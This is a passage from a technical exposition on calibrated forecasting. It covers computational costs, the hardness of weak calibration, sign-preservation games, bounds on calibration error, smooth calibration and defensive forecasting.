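The first left-hand side rises with $w$ and the second falls, so $v$ is smallest where they are equal, at $w=\tfrac12$ and $v=0.0375$. This $v$ equals the permitted value of $(\bar m-\pi)\cdot\pi$, and the solution is the same fair coin as before.

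The program has an optimal solution that mixes at most as many forecasts as there are outcomes. With two outcomes, the forecaster never needs to mix more than two forecasts on any day, however fine the grid is.

### An approximate solution by multiplicative weights

Mannor and Stoltz also suggest solving the program approximately, by a method from Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. The forecaster plays an imaginary game against the weather many times before announcing anything:

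1. Give every forecast the same weight.
2. Find the outcome that is worst for the current mixture.
3. Reduce the weight of each forecast that does badly under that outcome, and increase the weight of each that does well, by multiplying it by a factor that depends on its cost.
4. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, return to step 2, and finally use the average of all the mixtures.

In Fudenberg and Levine's one-day game for the ten-day record, the exact solution chose the forecast 0.25 with probability 0.623. This method starts that probability at 0.5 and multiplies each weight by $e^{-\text{loss}/2}$ after each round. In the first five rounds, it chooses 0.25 with probabilities 0.5, 0.608, 0.707, 0.569 and 0.672, which average 0.611.

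The forecaster needs about $(\ln N)/\delta^2$ rounds to bring every constraint within $\delta$ of being satisfied. Each round takes about $A\times N$ steps, where $A$ is the number of outcomes. Mannor and Stoltz set $\delta$ to about $\varepsilon$ and conclude that each day's computation takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(A+1)}$ steps, ignoring logarithms. For two outcomes they print this as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but their formula gives $1/\varepsilon^3$.

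### Cheaper methods for two outcomes

By Mannor and Stoltz's count, Foster's rule takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps a day, because the forecaster looks through the whole grid for a suitable pair of neighbours. Abernethy and colleagues reduced the daily cost to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Their forecaster uses the grid $0, 1/N, \dots, 1$ and keeps a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 for each entry, which rises when it rains more often than that forecast implied. A day has four steps:

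1. If $\theta$ is zero or negative for the forecast 0, announce 0. If it is zero or positive for the forecast 1, announce 1.
2. Otherwise, look at the entry halfway between. If its $\theta$ is positive, continue with the upper half of the grid, and if not, with the lower half. Repeat until only two neighbours remain, the lower with a positive $\theta$ and the upper without.
3. Draw between them, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their $\theta$s.
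4. After the weather is known, add to each of the two $\theta$s a small multiple of the outcome minus the forecast, weighted by that forecast's probability. Cut off any value that leaves the range from −1 to 1.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm subtracts, but the costs defined earlier in the paper require adding. The step is a form of gradient descent, the no-regret method that the paper converts into an approachability strategy. With 1,025 grid entries, step 2 needs ten comparisons. The calibration error beyond that due to rounding is of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, as with Foster's rule.

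The halving search also speeds up Foster's own rule, and it stops early if it finds an interval in balance. The proof of calibration still holds because it works for any interval in balance and any suitable pair.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the first three rows, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Daily computation | Order of cost | For $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
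| Mannor and Stoltz's forecaster | projection and approximate linear program | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| Internal regret | linear equations | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |
| Foster's rule | search through the grid | $1/\varepsilon$ | 100 |
| Abernethy and colleagues' forecaster | search by halving | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 7 |

A computer can do a million simple steps in a fraction of a second, so any of these methods is fast enough for a daily rain forecast. None of them has a proven cumulative error that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, which Zhang's 2026 algorithm achieves.

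Using the learner of Abernethy and colleagues also fixes a mistake in Mannor and Stoltz's estimate of the computation required. A tolerance of $\delta$ in the linear program keeps the average payoff within a Euclidean distance of about $\sqrt\delta$ of the target. Mannor and Stoltz infer that the tolerance adds at most $\delta$ to the calibration error, but this does not follow. The calibration error is a sum of absolute values, which is never smaller than the Euclidean length, and $\sqrt\delta$ is larger than $\delta$. If the forecaster replaces the direction $\bar m-\pi$ with numbers between −1 and 1, as Abernethy and colleagues do, a tolerance of $\delta$ does add at most $\delta$.

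### Why more outcomes make the grid explode

With more than two outcomes, forecasts no longer lie on a line, so the forecaster cannot look for neighbours on either side of a sign change. The general methods still work, but the grid becomes enormous. If every probability must be a multiple of 10%, the number of possible forecasts is:

| Outcomes | Forecasts on the grid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
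| 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 20,030,010 |

The actual growth is even faster, because the rounding errors of the separate probabilities add up, and keeping their sum below a fixed $\varepsilon$ requires a finer grid. Mannor and Stoltz's method takes $\varepsilon^{-(A+1)}$ steps a day, which is $10^{11}$ for $A=10$ outcomes and $\varepsilon=0.1$. They estimate that the internal-regret method takes $\varepsilon^{-2(A-1)}$ steps a day, or $10^{18}$ in the same case.

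Jacob Abernethy and Shie Mannor asked in 2011 whether an efficient method exists for many outcomes. The first answer was no, but it concerned a different kind of calibration.

### The hardness of weak calibration

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, studied a weaker requirement that deterministic forecasters can meet. It splits each day's weight among several neighbouring grid entries. With two outcomes and a grid of multiples of 0.1, for example, a forecast of 0.37 counts 30% towards 0.3 and 70% towards 0.4.

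Hazan and Kakade show that a fast method for weak calibration would also find approximate Nash equilibria quickly. Take a game in which two players have $d$ moves each, and let the forecaster predict the pair of moves, which has $d^2$ possible outcomes. A program simulates the players:

1. The forecaster announces a probability for every pair of moves.
2. Each player finds a best reply to the moves predicted for the other. The program smooths these replies so that a small change in the forecast changes them only slightly.
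3. The program draws both moves from the replies and shows them to the forecaster.

At the end, the program picks a random day, replaces that day's forecast with a neighbouring grid entry $p$, and computes the players' replies to $p$. On the days with forecasts near $p$, the players' moves roughly followed these replies. If the forecaster is weakly calibrated, the moves on those days also matched $p$. The replies to $p$ are therefore close to $p$, so each player's reply is nearly a best reply to the other's, and the replies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

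Computing a Nash equilibrium is the best-known problem in a class called PPAD. A combinatorial principle guarantees that every problem in this class has a solution (Goldberg, 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*), but it does not provide a fast way to find one. Most researchers believe that some problems in PPAD have no fast algorithm, even a randomised one. If so, no method achieves weak calibration in total time polynomial in both the number of outcomes and $1/\varepsilon$.

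The result does not cover forecasters who pick their forecast at random and hide the draw, because the players in step 2 respond to the announced forecast. A randomised forecaster's guarantee holds only if the outcome does not depend on that day's draw. The result also leaves open whether weak calibration is feasible for a fixed accuracy, such as 0.1, as the number of outcomes grows.

Foster and Hart's randomised methods use a minimax argument, which leads to a linear program, while their deterministic methods have to find a fixed point, a forecast that some function leaves unchanged. Hazan and Kakade's algorithm uses a calibrated forecaster to find a fixed point of the players' replies.

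### Calibration without a grid

Hazan and Kakade left the case of randomised forecasters open. Binghui Peng's *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* resolves it for any fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$ with a method that takes about $A\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps a day. The forecaster runs about $\ln(A)/\varepsilon^2$ sub-forecasters and picks one at random each day. Each sub-forecaster divides time into periods of its own fixed length and announces the average outcome so far in the current period, mixed with a small share of the uniform distribution. It updates this average $1/\varepsilon^4$ times per period, and the next sub-forecaster uses the intervals between these updates as its periods.

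A sub-forecaster does badly if the outcomes keep changing within its periods, for example if the first part of a period is all rain and the next all snow. The shorter periods then contain a less varied mixture of outcomes than the long one, which makes them easier for the next sub-forecaster. Peng measures variety by entropy, which is at most $\ln A$ and never negative. The average drop in entropy from one sub-forecaster to the next is therefore at most $\ln A$ divided by the number of sub-forecasters, or about $\varepsilon^2$. The average calibration error is of the order of the square root of this drop, which is $\varepsilon$.

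Each day's calculation is short, but the proof guarantees a bound on the calibration error only after an enormous number of days. With ten outcomes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the forecaster uses about 230 sub-forecasters, and the expected calibration error is guaranteed to be at most 0.5 after about $10^{930}$ days. The grid method needs far fewer days for so few outcomes.

In Peng's proof that no method can be polynomial in both $A$ and $1/\varepsilon$, the adversary divides the outcomes into blocks. In the first block, one randomly chosen outcome stays likely for a long stretch before another replaces it. During each stretch, the likely outcome in the second block changes in the same way but faster, and the pattern continues through the remaining blocks. A forecaster who always announces the true probabilities needs a new forecast for every combination of likely outcomes, so few days share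 each forecast and chance has a large effect on each group. Reusing an old forecast makes the groups larger, but that forecast probably gives the wrong probability to whichever outcome has since become likely.

The proof works even if the forecaster knows each day's probabilities and has unlimited computing power, so it requires no assumption about PPAD.

The harmonic-weights method of Fishelson and Mohri needs fewer days than Peng's but requires more calculation. Each new stored average uses all past outcomes, so computing it directly takes about $A\times t$ steps on day $t$. The weights depend only on how long ago each outcome occurred, so the forecaster can process outcomes in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. When a block is complete, a fast Fourier transform adds its contribution to many future averages at once. This reduces the average number of steps a day to the order of $A\log^2T$.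 For a million days, $\log_2^2T$ is about 400, while the direct method would add up an average of 500,000 past outcomes a day.

If each day counts only towards the forecast drawn that day, the forecaster might draw each of thousands of stored averages only once, and a single day's outcome is rarely close to its forecast. Fishelson and Mohri therefore keep the probabilities fixed for a block of days, draw a new forecast from them each day, and treat the block's average outcome as a single outcome. With ten outcomes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their proof uses blocks of 8,000 days.

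The same method can forecast many events at once, such as rain in each of $n$ cities. The error on each group of days is then measured in the city where it is largest. A grid would need a separate entry for every combination of the cities' probabilities, and all earlier methods needed a number of days exponential in $n$. Fishelson and Mohri's method needs $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ days, the first bound for this problem that is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$.

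## How fast the calibration error can fall

With two possible outcomes, the best of the older methods guarantee an expected cumulative calibration error of order $T^{2/3}$. For more than twenty years, nobody could improve this exponent or prove that it was the best possible. Until 2020, the only known lower bound, an amount of error no forecaster can avoid, came from outcomes decided by coin tosses.

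An adversary who tosses a fair coin each day to decide the weather forces an error of order $\sqrt T$. If the forecaster announces the correct probability of 0.5 every day, the number of rainy days differs from $T/2$ by about $0.4\sqrt T$ on average, or about 12,600 days in a billion. No other way of forecasting can reduce this error by more than a constant factor. The adversary is oblivious, because the tosses do not depend on the forecasts.

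### Why a stronger adversary is hard to find

Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, found the first adversary who forces an error that grows faster than $\sqrt T$. They start with an obvious plan that fails. Suppose the adversary splits 1,000 days into ten blocks of 100 and sets the chance of rain at 10% in the first block, 20% in the second, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who announces the true chance each day uses ten different forecasts. Grouping the days by forecast and adding up the random errors in the ten groups gives an expected error of about 30 rainy days. With $T^{1/3}$ blocks, a truthful forecaster's error is of order $T^{2/3}$. But the forecaster can instead announce the average chance, 0.55, every day. All the days then form one group, and the expected error at the end is only about 10.

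The adversary can exploit this by abandoning the plan early. After 250 days, the forecasts of 0.55 have implied 137.5 rainy days, but only about 45 have occurred. If the adversary now keeps every remaining day dry, the forecaster can never make up the shortfall, because a dry day cannot raise any forecast's gap. The same method works whenever the cumulative error reaches some level $B$. Either the positive gaps or the negative gaps then add up to at least $B/2$ in size. The adversary makes every remaining day rainy in the first case and dry in the second, so the error stays at least $B/2$. The adversary therefore needs the error to be large at some point, but not necessarily on the last day.

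The forecaster can also offset old errors with forecasts it knows are wrong. Suppose fair coin tosses decide the weather for the first third of the days, then it rains throughout the second third and stays dry throughout the last. A forecaster who announces 0.5 during the coin tosses has a gap of order $\sqrt T$ at the end of them. If it has rained too rarely, the forecaster keeps announcing 0.5 in the second third, despite knowing that it will rain, until the gap has closed. If it has rained too often, the forecaster does the same on the dry days in the last third.

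To prevent this, the adversary can "sidestep". If it rained on more than half of the days with a 50% forecast, the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, so that forecasting 50% again would on average increase the surplus. After a surplus at 75%, the adversary moves to 87.5%, and after a shortfall, to 62.5%. The forecaster can't repair any of these errors, but each step halves the range of probabilities the adversary can still use. After about $\log_2 T$ steps, or 30 for a billion days, the range is so narrow that a single forecast is accurate enough for all of it. This strategy therefore forces an error of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ at most. To force a larger one, the adversary has to let the forecaster repair some errors while protecting many others.

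### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant study this trade-off in a game on a row of empty cells. Each cell stands for a narrow range of chances of rain, increasing from left to right. In each round one player, the pointer, chooses an empty cell, and the other, the labeller, puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus means that it rained more often than forecast, and a minus means that it rained less often.

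A plus disappears if the pointer later chooses a cell to its left, because a lower chance of rain would let the forecaster reuse the old forecast to cancel the surplus. Likewise, a minus disappears if the pointer later chooses a cell to its right. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to remain at the end, and may stop at any time.

If the pointer works through seven cells from left to right, the labeller can answer with a minus every time, so that only the last minus survives. The pointer does better with a binary search, always choosing the middle of the remaining cells and moving right after a plus and left after a minus.

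| Round | Cell | Sign | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + | · · · + · · · |
| 2 | 6 | − | · · · + · − · |
| 3 | 5 | + | · · · + + − · |

All three signs remain, whatever the labeller does. In this example, choosing cell 1, 2 or 3 in a fourth round would remove both pluses, and choosing cell 7 would remove the minus.

Binary search preserves every sign but lasts only 19 rounds on a million cells. Qiao and Valiant preserve more signs by nesting one game inside another. Binary search on 255 cells preserves eight signs in eight rounds. Replacing each cell with a block of 255 cells gives a board of 65,025 cells. The pointer plays a complete eight-round game inside one block, treats the more common sign there as the sign of the whole block, and uses binary search to choose the next block. Later blocks therefore lie on the side where the more common signs are preserved. At least four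 signs survive in each of the first seven blocks and all eight survive in the last, for a total of at least 36, compared with 15 for binary search on the same board.

Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of cells by 255, the number of rounds by 8, and the number of surviving signs by at least 4.5. On a board of $k$ cells, this gives about $k^{0.271}$ surviving signs after $k^{0.375}$ rounds.

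### Turning the pointer's strategy into an adversary

The adversary divides the $T$ days into $r$ equal epochs, one for each round of the game, and the probabilities from $1/3$ to $2/3$ into $k$ equal slices, one for each cell. Each epoch has three steps:

1. The pointer's strategy chooses a cell.
2. It rains independently each day with the probability at the middle of that cell's slice.
3. The adversary adds up the gaps of all forecasts within the slice and puts a plus in the cell if the surpluses are at least as large as the shortfalls, and a minus otherwise.

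The forecaster therefore unknowingly acts as the labeller. In any epoch, at least half of the forecasts are inside the slice or at least half are outside it.

If they are inside, random variation creates an error of order $\sqrt{T/r}$, much as it does with fair coins. While the sign survives, all later chances of rain lie on the side where reusing the old forecasts tends to increase this error. If $s$ signs survive, the total error is of order $s\sqrt{T/r}$.

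If the forecasts are outside, each differs from the true chance by at least $1/(6k)$. These differences add up to an error of order $T/(rk)$ in one epoch, and the adversary can preserve half of it by stopping early.

The adversary can count on the smaller of the two amounts. If the pointer preserves about $k^\beta$ signs in $k^\alpha$ rounds, the best choice of $k$ makes the two amounts equal, and the error is of order $T^c$ with

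$$c=\frac{2\beta+1}{\alpha+2\beta+2},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. For the nested strategy, $c$ is just over 0.528. Even a pointer who preserved a fixed fraction of $k$ signs in $k$ rounds would only reach $3/5$ by this argument. The adversary is adaptive, since both the choice of cells and the decision to stop early depend on the forecasts.

### Reusing emptied cells

In 2024 Dagan and colleagues changed the rules so that the pointer may choose a cell again after its sign has disappeared. This allows for an adversary who returns to an earlier chance of rain once the forecaster has repaired the error there. The labeller may also leave in place signs that the original rules would remove.

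With these changes, the game can be used to construct forecasters as well as adversaries:

- If the labeller can hold the surviving signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ after $n$ rounds on $n$ cells, some forecaster guarantees an expected error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.
- If the pointer can preserve order $n^\beta$ signs in $n^\alpha$ rounds on $n$ cells, some adversary forces an error of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\alpha+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

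If the pointer could always preserve a fixed fraction of $n$ signs in $n$ rounds, we would have $\alpha=\beta=1$, and the second result would give the exponent $2/3$. The old exponent is therefore the best possible only if the pointer can make the number of surviving signs grow almost as fast as $n$.

The second result also improves on Qiao and Valiant's use of the same strategy. They could count the error from forecasts outside the slice only for a single epoch. The new adversary ends an epoch when either kind of error has grown by a set amount, so every surviving sign accounts for an error of that order. With this change, the nested strategy would give an exponent of about 0.535 instead of 0.528.

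The two results do not determine the optimal exponent. If exactly $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs survived $n$ rounds, the adversary could force an exponent of $2/3-\varepsilon/3$, while the forecaster would guarantee only $2/3-\varepsilon/18$.

### How the labeller keeps the number of signs down

Dagan and colleagues proved that the labeller can achieve some $\varepsilon>0$, so the exponent $2/3$ is not the best possible. Their labeller splits the board in half and runs a copy of the strategy on each half, recursively, down to single cells. They aim to show that at most about $n^\alpha t^\beta$ signs survive $t$ rounds on $n$ cells, for some $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $\alpha+\beta<1$.

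Suppose this bound holds on each half and the pointer spends $t/2$ rounds in each. Adding the two bounds gives

$$2\left(\frac n2\right)^\alpha\left(\frac t2\right)^\beta=2^{1-\alpha-\beta}\,n^\alpha t^\beta,$$

which is slightly too large, because the factor $2^{1-\alpha-\beta}$ exceeds 1. The labeller needs to save only a small fixed proportion of the signs, and how this happens depends on the pointer.

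If the pointer spends at least two thirds of the rounds in one half, the two bounds already add up to less. If it spends a long time in each half and then goes back to the other, the removals reduce the total, because a sign in the right half removes every minus on the left and a sign in the left half removes every plus on the right.

The hardest case is a pointer who spends a long time in the left half and then moves to the right half for good. Every minus on the left disappears, but the pluses on both sides may survive. The labeller then favours minuses on the right. This leaves fewer pluses there, and the minuses removed on the left offset the extra minuses on the right. Since the labeller doesn't know whether the pointer will come back, the labeller guesses the number of rounds and increases the guess by at least a constant factor whenever it proves too small.

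Dagan and colleagues do not give a value for $\varepsilon$. Their proof shows only that a suitable positive number exists.

### Removing old bias and placing new bias

The proof that turns the labeller's strategy into a forecaster begins like Hart's minimax proof, by assuming that the forecaster knows today's chance of rain, $e$. The bias of a forecast $d$ is the sum of $e-d$ over the days on which the forecaster announced $d$. Hart's forecaster keeps the bias small by rounding $e$ to a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ forecasts. The new forecaster lets bias build up in the hope of cancelling it later, and needs fewer distinct forecasts, which reduces the error due to luck.

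Each day the forecaster tries two moves in order:

1. **Removing old bias.** Look for an earlier forecast with a positive bias that is higher than today's $e$, or one with a negative bias that is lower. Announcing it again reduces the bias. The forecaster does this only if the bias is greater than one rainy day, so that a single day cannot reverse it.
2. **Placing new bias.** If there is nothing to remove, find the cell that contains $e$. If the cell is empty, ask the labeller for a sign. For a plus, announce a number a little below $e$, which creates a positive bias, and for a minus, announce one a little above.

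For example, suppose the chance of rain is 45% for 100 days, and the labeller puts a plus in the cell that covers 40% to 50%. The forecaster announces 0.4 each day and builds up a bias of five rainy days. The chance of rain then drops to 30%. The forecaster announces 0.4 for another 40 days, and the bias falls by 0.1 a day until it reaches one. Because all 140 days share a single forecast, the expected error due to luck is about 4.6 rainy days, compared with about 6.3 if the forecaster had announced the true chances, 0.45 and 0.3.

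If the chance of rain had stayed above 40%, the forecaster could not have removed the bias, and the plus would have survived. The number of surviving signs therefore limits the bias left at the end.

The forecaster plays many such games at once, with cells of different widths and different limits on the bias a cell may hold. When a cell reaches its limit, the forecaster switches to a game with a higher limit or narrower cells. Narrow cells create less bias per day but lead to more forecasts. The forecaster uses them only after the wider cells above them have reached their limits, which takes many days, so their number stays small. There are about $(\log T)^2$ games in all. Without a clever labeller, the same construction gives $T^{2/3}$ again.

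### An adversary who ignores the forecasts

Qiao and Valiant conjectured that an adversary could force a calibration error above $\sqrt T$ by choosing outcomes at random, without reacting to the forecasts. Dagan and colleagues proved this using a pointer who picks the whole list of cells at random before the game, so the choices cannot depend on the signs.

The smallest version of their strategy uses four cells and two rounds. The pointer tosses a coin to choose one of the two middle cells, then another to choose one of the two end cells. The labeller's first sign survives if it is a plus and the end cell is on the right, or if it is a minus and the end cell is on the left, so its chance of surviving is one half whichever sign the labeller picks. The second sign always survives because it is the last, so the expected number of surviving signs is 1.5.

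With whole-number parameters $d\ge k$, the general strategy lasts $\binom dk$ rounds on a board of $\binom dk2^{d-k}$ cells, and every sign survives with probability at least $2^{-k}$, whatever the labeller does. With $d=20$ and $k=3$, the pointer plays 1,140 rounds on about 149 million cells and preserves at least 142 signs on average, compared with 27 for binary search on the same board.

The adversary converts the list of cells into chances of rain between 25% and 75% for successive batches of days, so it can draw all the weather before the first day. The proof shows that each forecast adds at least a certain amount to the expected final error, even if the forecaster has a copy of the adversary's method. A forecast far from the true chance adds bias, and one close to it is still subject to random variation in the weather. Setting $k$ to about 15% of $d$ gives the largest exponent, 0.54389.

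This is the best lower bound so far for either kind of adversary. Nobody has shown whether reacting to the forecasts lets an adversary force an error with a larger exponent.

### An efficient algorithm

Like Hart's proof, the 2024 result does not give a practical forecasting method, because the two moves require knowing today's chance of rain. In July 2026 Zhang replaced this number with a random one, chosen so that the resulting errors tend to cancel.

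The possible stand-ins are spaced $1/\sqrt T$ apart. Each morning the forecaster works through these steps:

1. For every stand-in $x$, work out which forecast the two moves would produce if the chance of rain were $x$.
2. Look up that forecast's residual, $R(x)$, which is the number of rainy days on which the forecaster has used it minus the sum of the stand-ins on all the days of its use.
3. Choose probabilities for the stand-ins that make the expected value of $R(x)(a-x)$ as small as possible in the worse of the two cases, rain ($a=1$) and dry ($a=0$).
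4. Draw a stand-in and announce the forecast that goes with it.

Suppose 0.40 leads to a forecast with a residual of $+3$, and 0.41 to one with a residual of $-2$. If the forecaster draws 0.40 with probability 0.4 and 0.41 with probability 0.6, the expected value in step 3 is

$$0.4\times3\,(a-0.40)-0.6\times2\,(a-0.41)=0.012,$$

whether or not it rains. This is the same kind of correction as in forecast hedging and Blackwell's theorem. It keeps the expected sum of the squared residuals to order $T$. Because the two moves use few different forecasts, the residuals add no more to the calibration error than luck did when the forecaster knew the true chance.

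Zhang's forecaster guarantees an error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}\log T$, with the same unstated $\varepsilon$ as before, and works against adaptive adversaries. The total computation is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$, which is efficient in the sense of being polynomial, but $T^{7/2}$ is already about $3\times10^{10}$ for 1,000 days and $10^{21}$ for a million. Zhang did not try to reduce it, and the count in the proof includes copying the full record of past states for every stand-in.

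### The first explicit exponent

In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson proved an upper bound of order $T^{0.662942288}$, the first with a stated exponent below $2/3$. They simplified the labeller's strategy from four phases to two. In the first phase, separate copies handle the two halves of the board until the pointer has visited both halves often enough. The visit that ends this phase removes all of one kind of sign from the busier half. In the second phase, a new copy handles the whole board for a limited time and favours the kind of sign just removed. The process then starts again.

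With fewer phases, they could search numerically for good settings and then verify them rigorously. This showed that at most about $n^{0.00825}t^{0.95746}$ signs survive $t$ rounds on $n$ cells. The exponents sum to 0.96571, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0343. Ignoring constants, the bound still allows 62% of the signs to survive a million rounds on a million cells.

They also improved the forecaster, which now needs only about $\log T$ games instead of $(\log T)^2$ and guarantees an error of order

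$$T^{(2+\varepsilon)/(3+2\varepsilon)}.$$

With the original conversion, the new labeller would have given an exponent of about 0.6648, so roughly half the gain comes from the better forecaster. The result does not include an efficient algorithm, but Zhang points out that any better strategy for the labeller would also improve the guarantee of the efficient method.

### A billion days

For a billion days, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds on the cumulative error are as follows.

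| Result | Exponent | Cumulative error | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from fair coins | 0.5 | 31,600 | oblivious |
| Lower bound of Qiao and Valiant | 0.528 | 56,500 | adaptive |
| Lower bound of Dagan and colleagues | 0.54389 | 78,500 | oblivious |
| Upper bound of Dai and Fishelson | 0.662942288 | 926,000 | either kind |
| Classical upper bound | 2/3 | 1,000,000 | either kind |

The new upper bound is only 7% below the classical one, and it would be half the classical one only after about $10^{81}$ days. In practice, the constants could easily outweigh this gain. The best upper bound is still almost twelve times the best lower bound, and this ratio grows with the number of days.

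## Forecasts that the adversary may see in advance

The forecasters of the earlier sections have to hide each day's draw because the calibration error jumps when a forecast changes slightly. Days with a forecast of 69.9% and days with a forecast of 70% form separate groups. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, give an extreme case. If it rains on half the days, a constant forecast of 50% has a calibration error of zero. If the forecaster shifts each day's forecast by a different tiny amount, each day forms its own group and the error jumps to about 0.5.

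If the score pools nearby forecasts, a deterministic forecaster can keep it small, even when the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

### Three ways of pooling

An adversary can make it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Foster and Hart (2018) answer this adversary in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* by forecasting 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, so the odd days are dry and the even days rainy. The ordinary calibration error is 0.5001, but all the forecasts are close to 50% and it rains on half the days.

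We can pool the forecasts by counting a day with forecast $c'$ towards the group around $c$ with weight $1-|c'-c|/\delta$, or zero if that is negative. With $\delta=0.1$, the group around 50.01% gives days at 50.01% a weight of 1 and days at 49.99% a weight of 0.998. The errors on dry and rainy days nearly cancel, leaving a pooled error of about 0.0005.

This works against only one adversary. A guarantee against all adversaries requires a definition that covers every reasonable way of pooling, and the literature contains three such definitions.

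Weak calibration comes from Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, a 2004 paper with a journal version from 2008. It requires that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w(c_t)(a_t-c_t)\to 0$$

for every function $w$ from forecasts to weights between 0 and 1 whose slope is bounded. The bound on the slope is essential. If $w$ could jump from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 0.5, it would pick out exactly the days that the adversary made rainy.

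Smooth calibration, which Foster and Hart introduced, replaces each day's error with a weighted average of the errors on all days with similar forecasts:

$$K_T^\Lambda=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\left|\frac{\sum_s\Lambda(c_s,c_t)(a_s-c_s)}{\sum_s\Lambda(c_s,c_t)}\right|.$$

Here $\Lambda(c',c)$ is the weight, such as the one in the example. The forecaster knows a limit $L$ in advance and must eventually keep this score below $\varepsilon$ for every $\Lambda$ whose slope is at most $L$.

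Continuous calibration divides each day among groups according to the forecast $c$. Group $i$ receives a share $w_i(c)$ that varies continuously with $c$, and the shares add up to 1. The score is the sum of the sizes of the groups' accumulated errors, divided by $T$. Foster and Hart (2021) require one deterministic rule to bring this score to zero for every such system of groups. They prove that such a rule is also weakly and smoothly calibrated, whatever the limits on the slopes.

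### Announcing a forecast that needs no correction

Let $G_i$ be the accumulated error of group $i$, that is, the sum of $w_i(c_t)(a_t-c_t)$ over the past days. For each possible forecast $c$, define the accumulated correction

$$\varphi(c)=\sum_i w_i(c)\,G_i.$$

It is positive if it has rained too often on days with forecasts similar to $c$, and negative if it has rained too rarely. Announcing $c$ changes the sum of the squares of the $G_i$ by

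$$2\varphi(c)(a-c)+\sum_i w_i(c)^2(a-c)^2.$$

The second part is at most 1. The forecaster makes the first part zero or negative as follows:

1. If $\varphi(0)\le0$, announce 0. The error $a-0$ cannot be negative, so the product cannot be positive.
2. If $\varphi(1)\ge0$, announce 1, for the mirror-image reason.
3. Otherwise $\varphi$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since it is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it is zero somewhere in between. Announce a forecast where it is zero.

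The sum of squares therefore grows by at most 1 a day. With $I$ groups, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the pooled error after $T$ days by $\sqrt{I/T}$, which is 0.033 for eleven groups and 10,000 days. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just in expectation.

In the ten-day record from the first section, the accumulated errors are $+2.5$ at 0.25 and $-3$ at 0.75. If a forecast between these values counts partly towards each, in proportion to its closeness, the correction is zero at $c=0.477$, which counts 54.5% towards 0.25 and 45.5% towards 0.75. Forecast hedging with gaps drew between 0.25 and 0.75 with these same probabilities, so the mean of its draw is 0.477. Under the pooled score, announcing this mean no longer opens a new group. The day's error is split between the two old groups in the same proportions as it would be, on average, by the draw.

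Foster and Hart cover all systems of groups at once by applying the method to one infinite list of groups, chosen so that controlling the errors on this list also controls them on every other system. Their earlier proof, from 2018, was much longer, but it produced a forecaster who needs to remember only a fixed number of recent days.

### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities instead of a single number, and the correction $\varphi(c)$ is a vector. The argument then uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in place of the intermediate value theorem. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself sends at least one point to itself.

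Foster and Hart use the map that shifts each forecast $c$ by $\varphi(c)$ and then, if the result is not a valid list of probabilities, moves it to the nearest valid one. At a fixed point $y$, the vector $\varphi(y)$ either is zero or points straight out of the set of valid forecasts. In both cases $\varphi(y)\cdot(a-y)\le0$ for every outcome $a$, which is enough for the proof. With two outcomes, the second case arises only when the forecaster announces a probability of 0 or 1.

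Kakade and Foster had used a similar map in an algorithm they named "Forecast the Fixed Point". They allow slightly negative probabilities, so that the shifted forecasts stay in the enlarged set, and then correct the announced forecast. They bring the error to zero by running the algorithm in phases, halving the target error each time.

Hazan and Kakade's result makes it unlikely that any method finds these fixed points quickly when there are many outcomes.

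### Rounding a public forecast in private

Pooling can serve people badly if they act on a sharp threshold. With the alternating forecasts above, a traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% would carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. Foster and Hart reply that the choice hardly matters when the forecast is close to the threshold, and that the traveller may as well switch gradually between taking the umbrella and leaving it. That is reasonable if the forecast is a good guide to the chance of rain, but in this example the traveller's losses are as large as they could be.

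Kakade and Foster's remedy, which the traveller can apply alone, is to round the public forecast at random. If the forecast is 0.8606, an observer who wants two decimals uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. The rounded forecasts are calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to the coarseness of the rounding. The adversary may know the public forecast but must not see the rounding before choosing the weather. In the example, the traveller would round both 50.01% and 49.99% to 50% on nearly every day, and so would treat wet and dry days alike.

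### Betting against the forecaster

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) reaches the same method through gambling. It adds a sceptic who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at the forecaster's odds. If the forecast is $p$, the sceptic can buy or sell tickets at price $p$ that pay 1 if it rains, so $s$ tickets bring a gain of $s(a-p)$, where $a$ is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. The sceptic must never risk going into debt. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, the chance of ever multiplying the capital by 100 would be at most 1%, so such a gain is good evidence against the forecasts.

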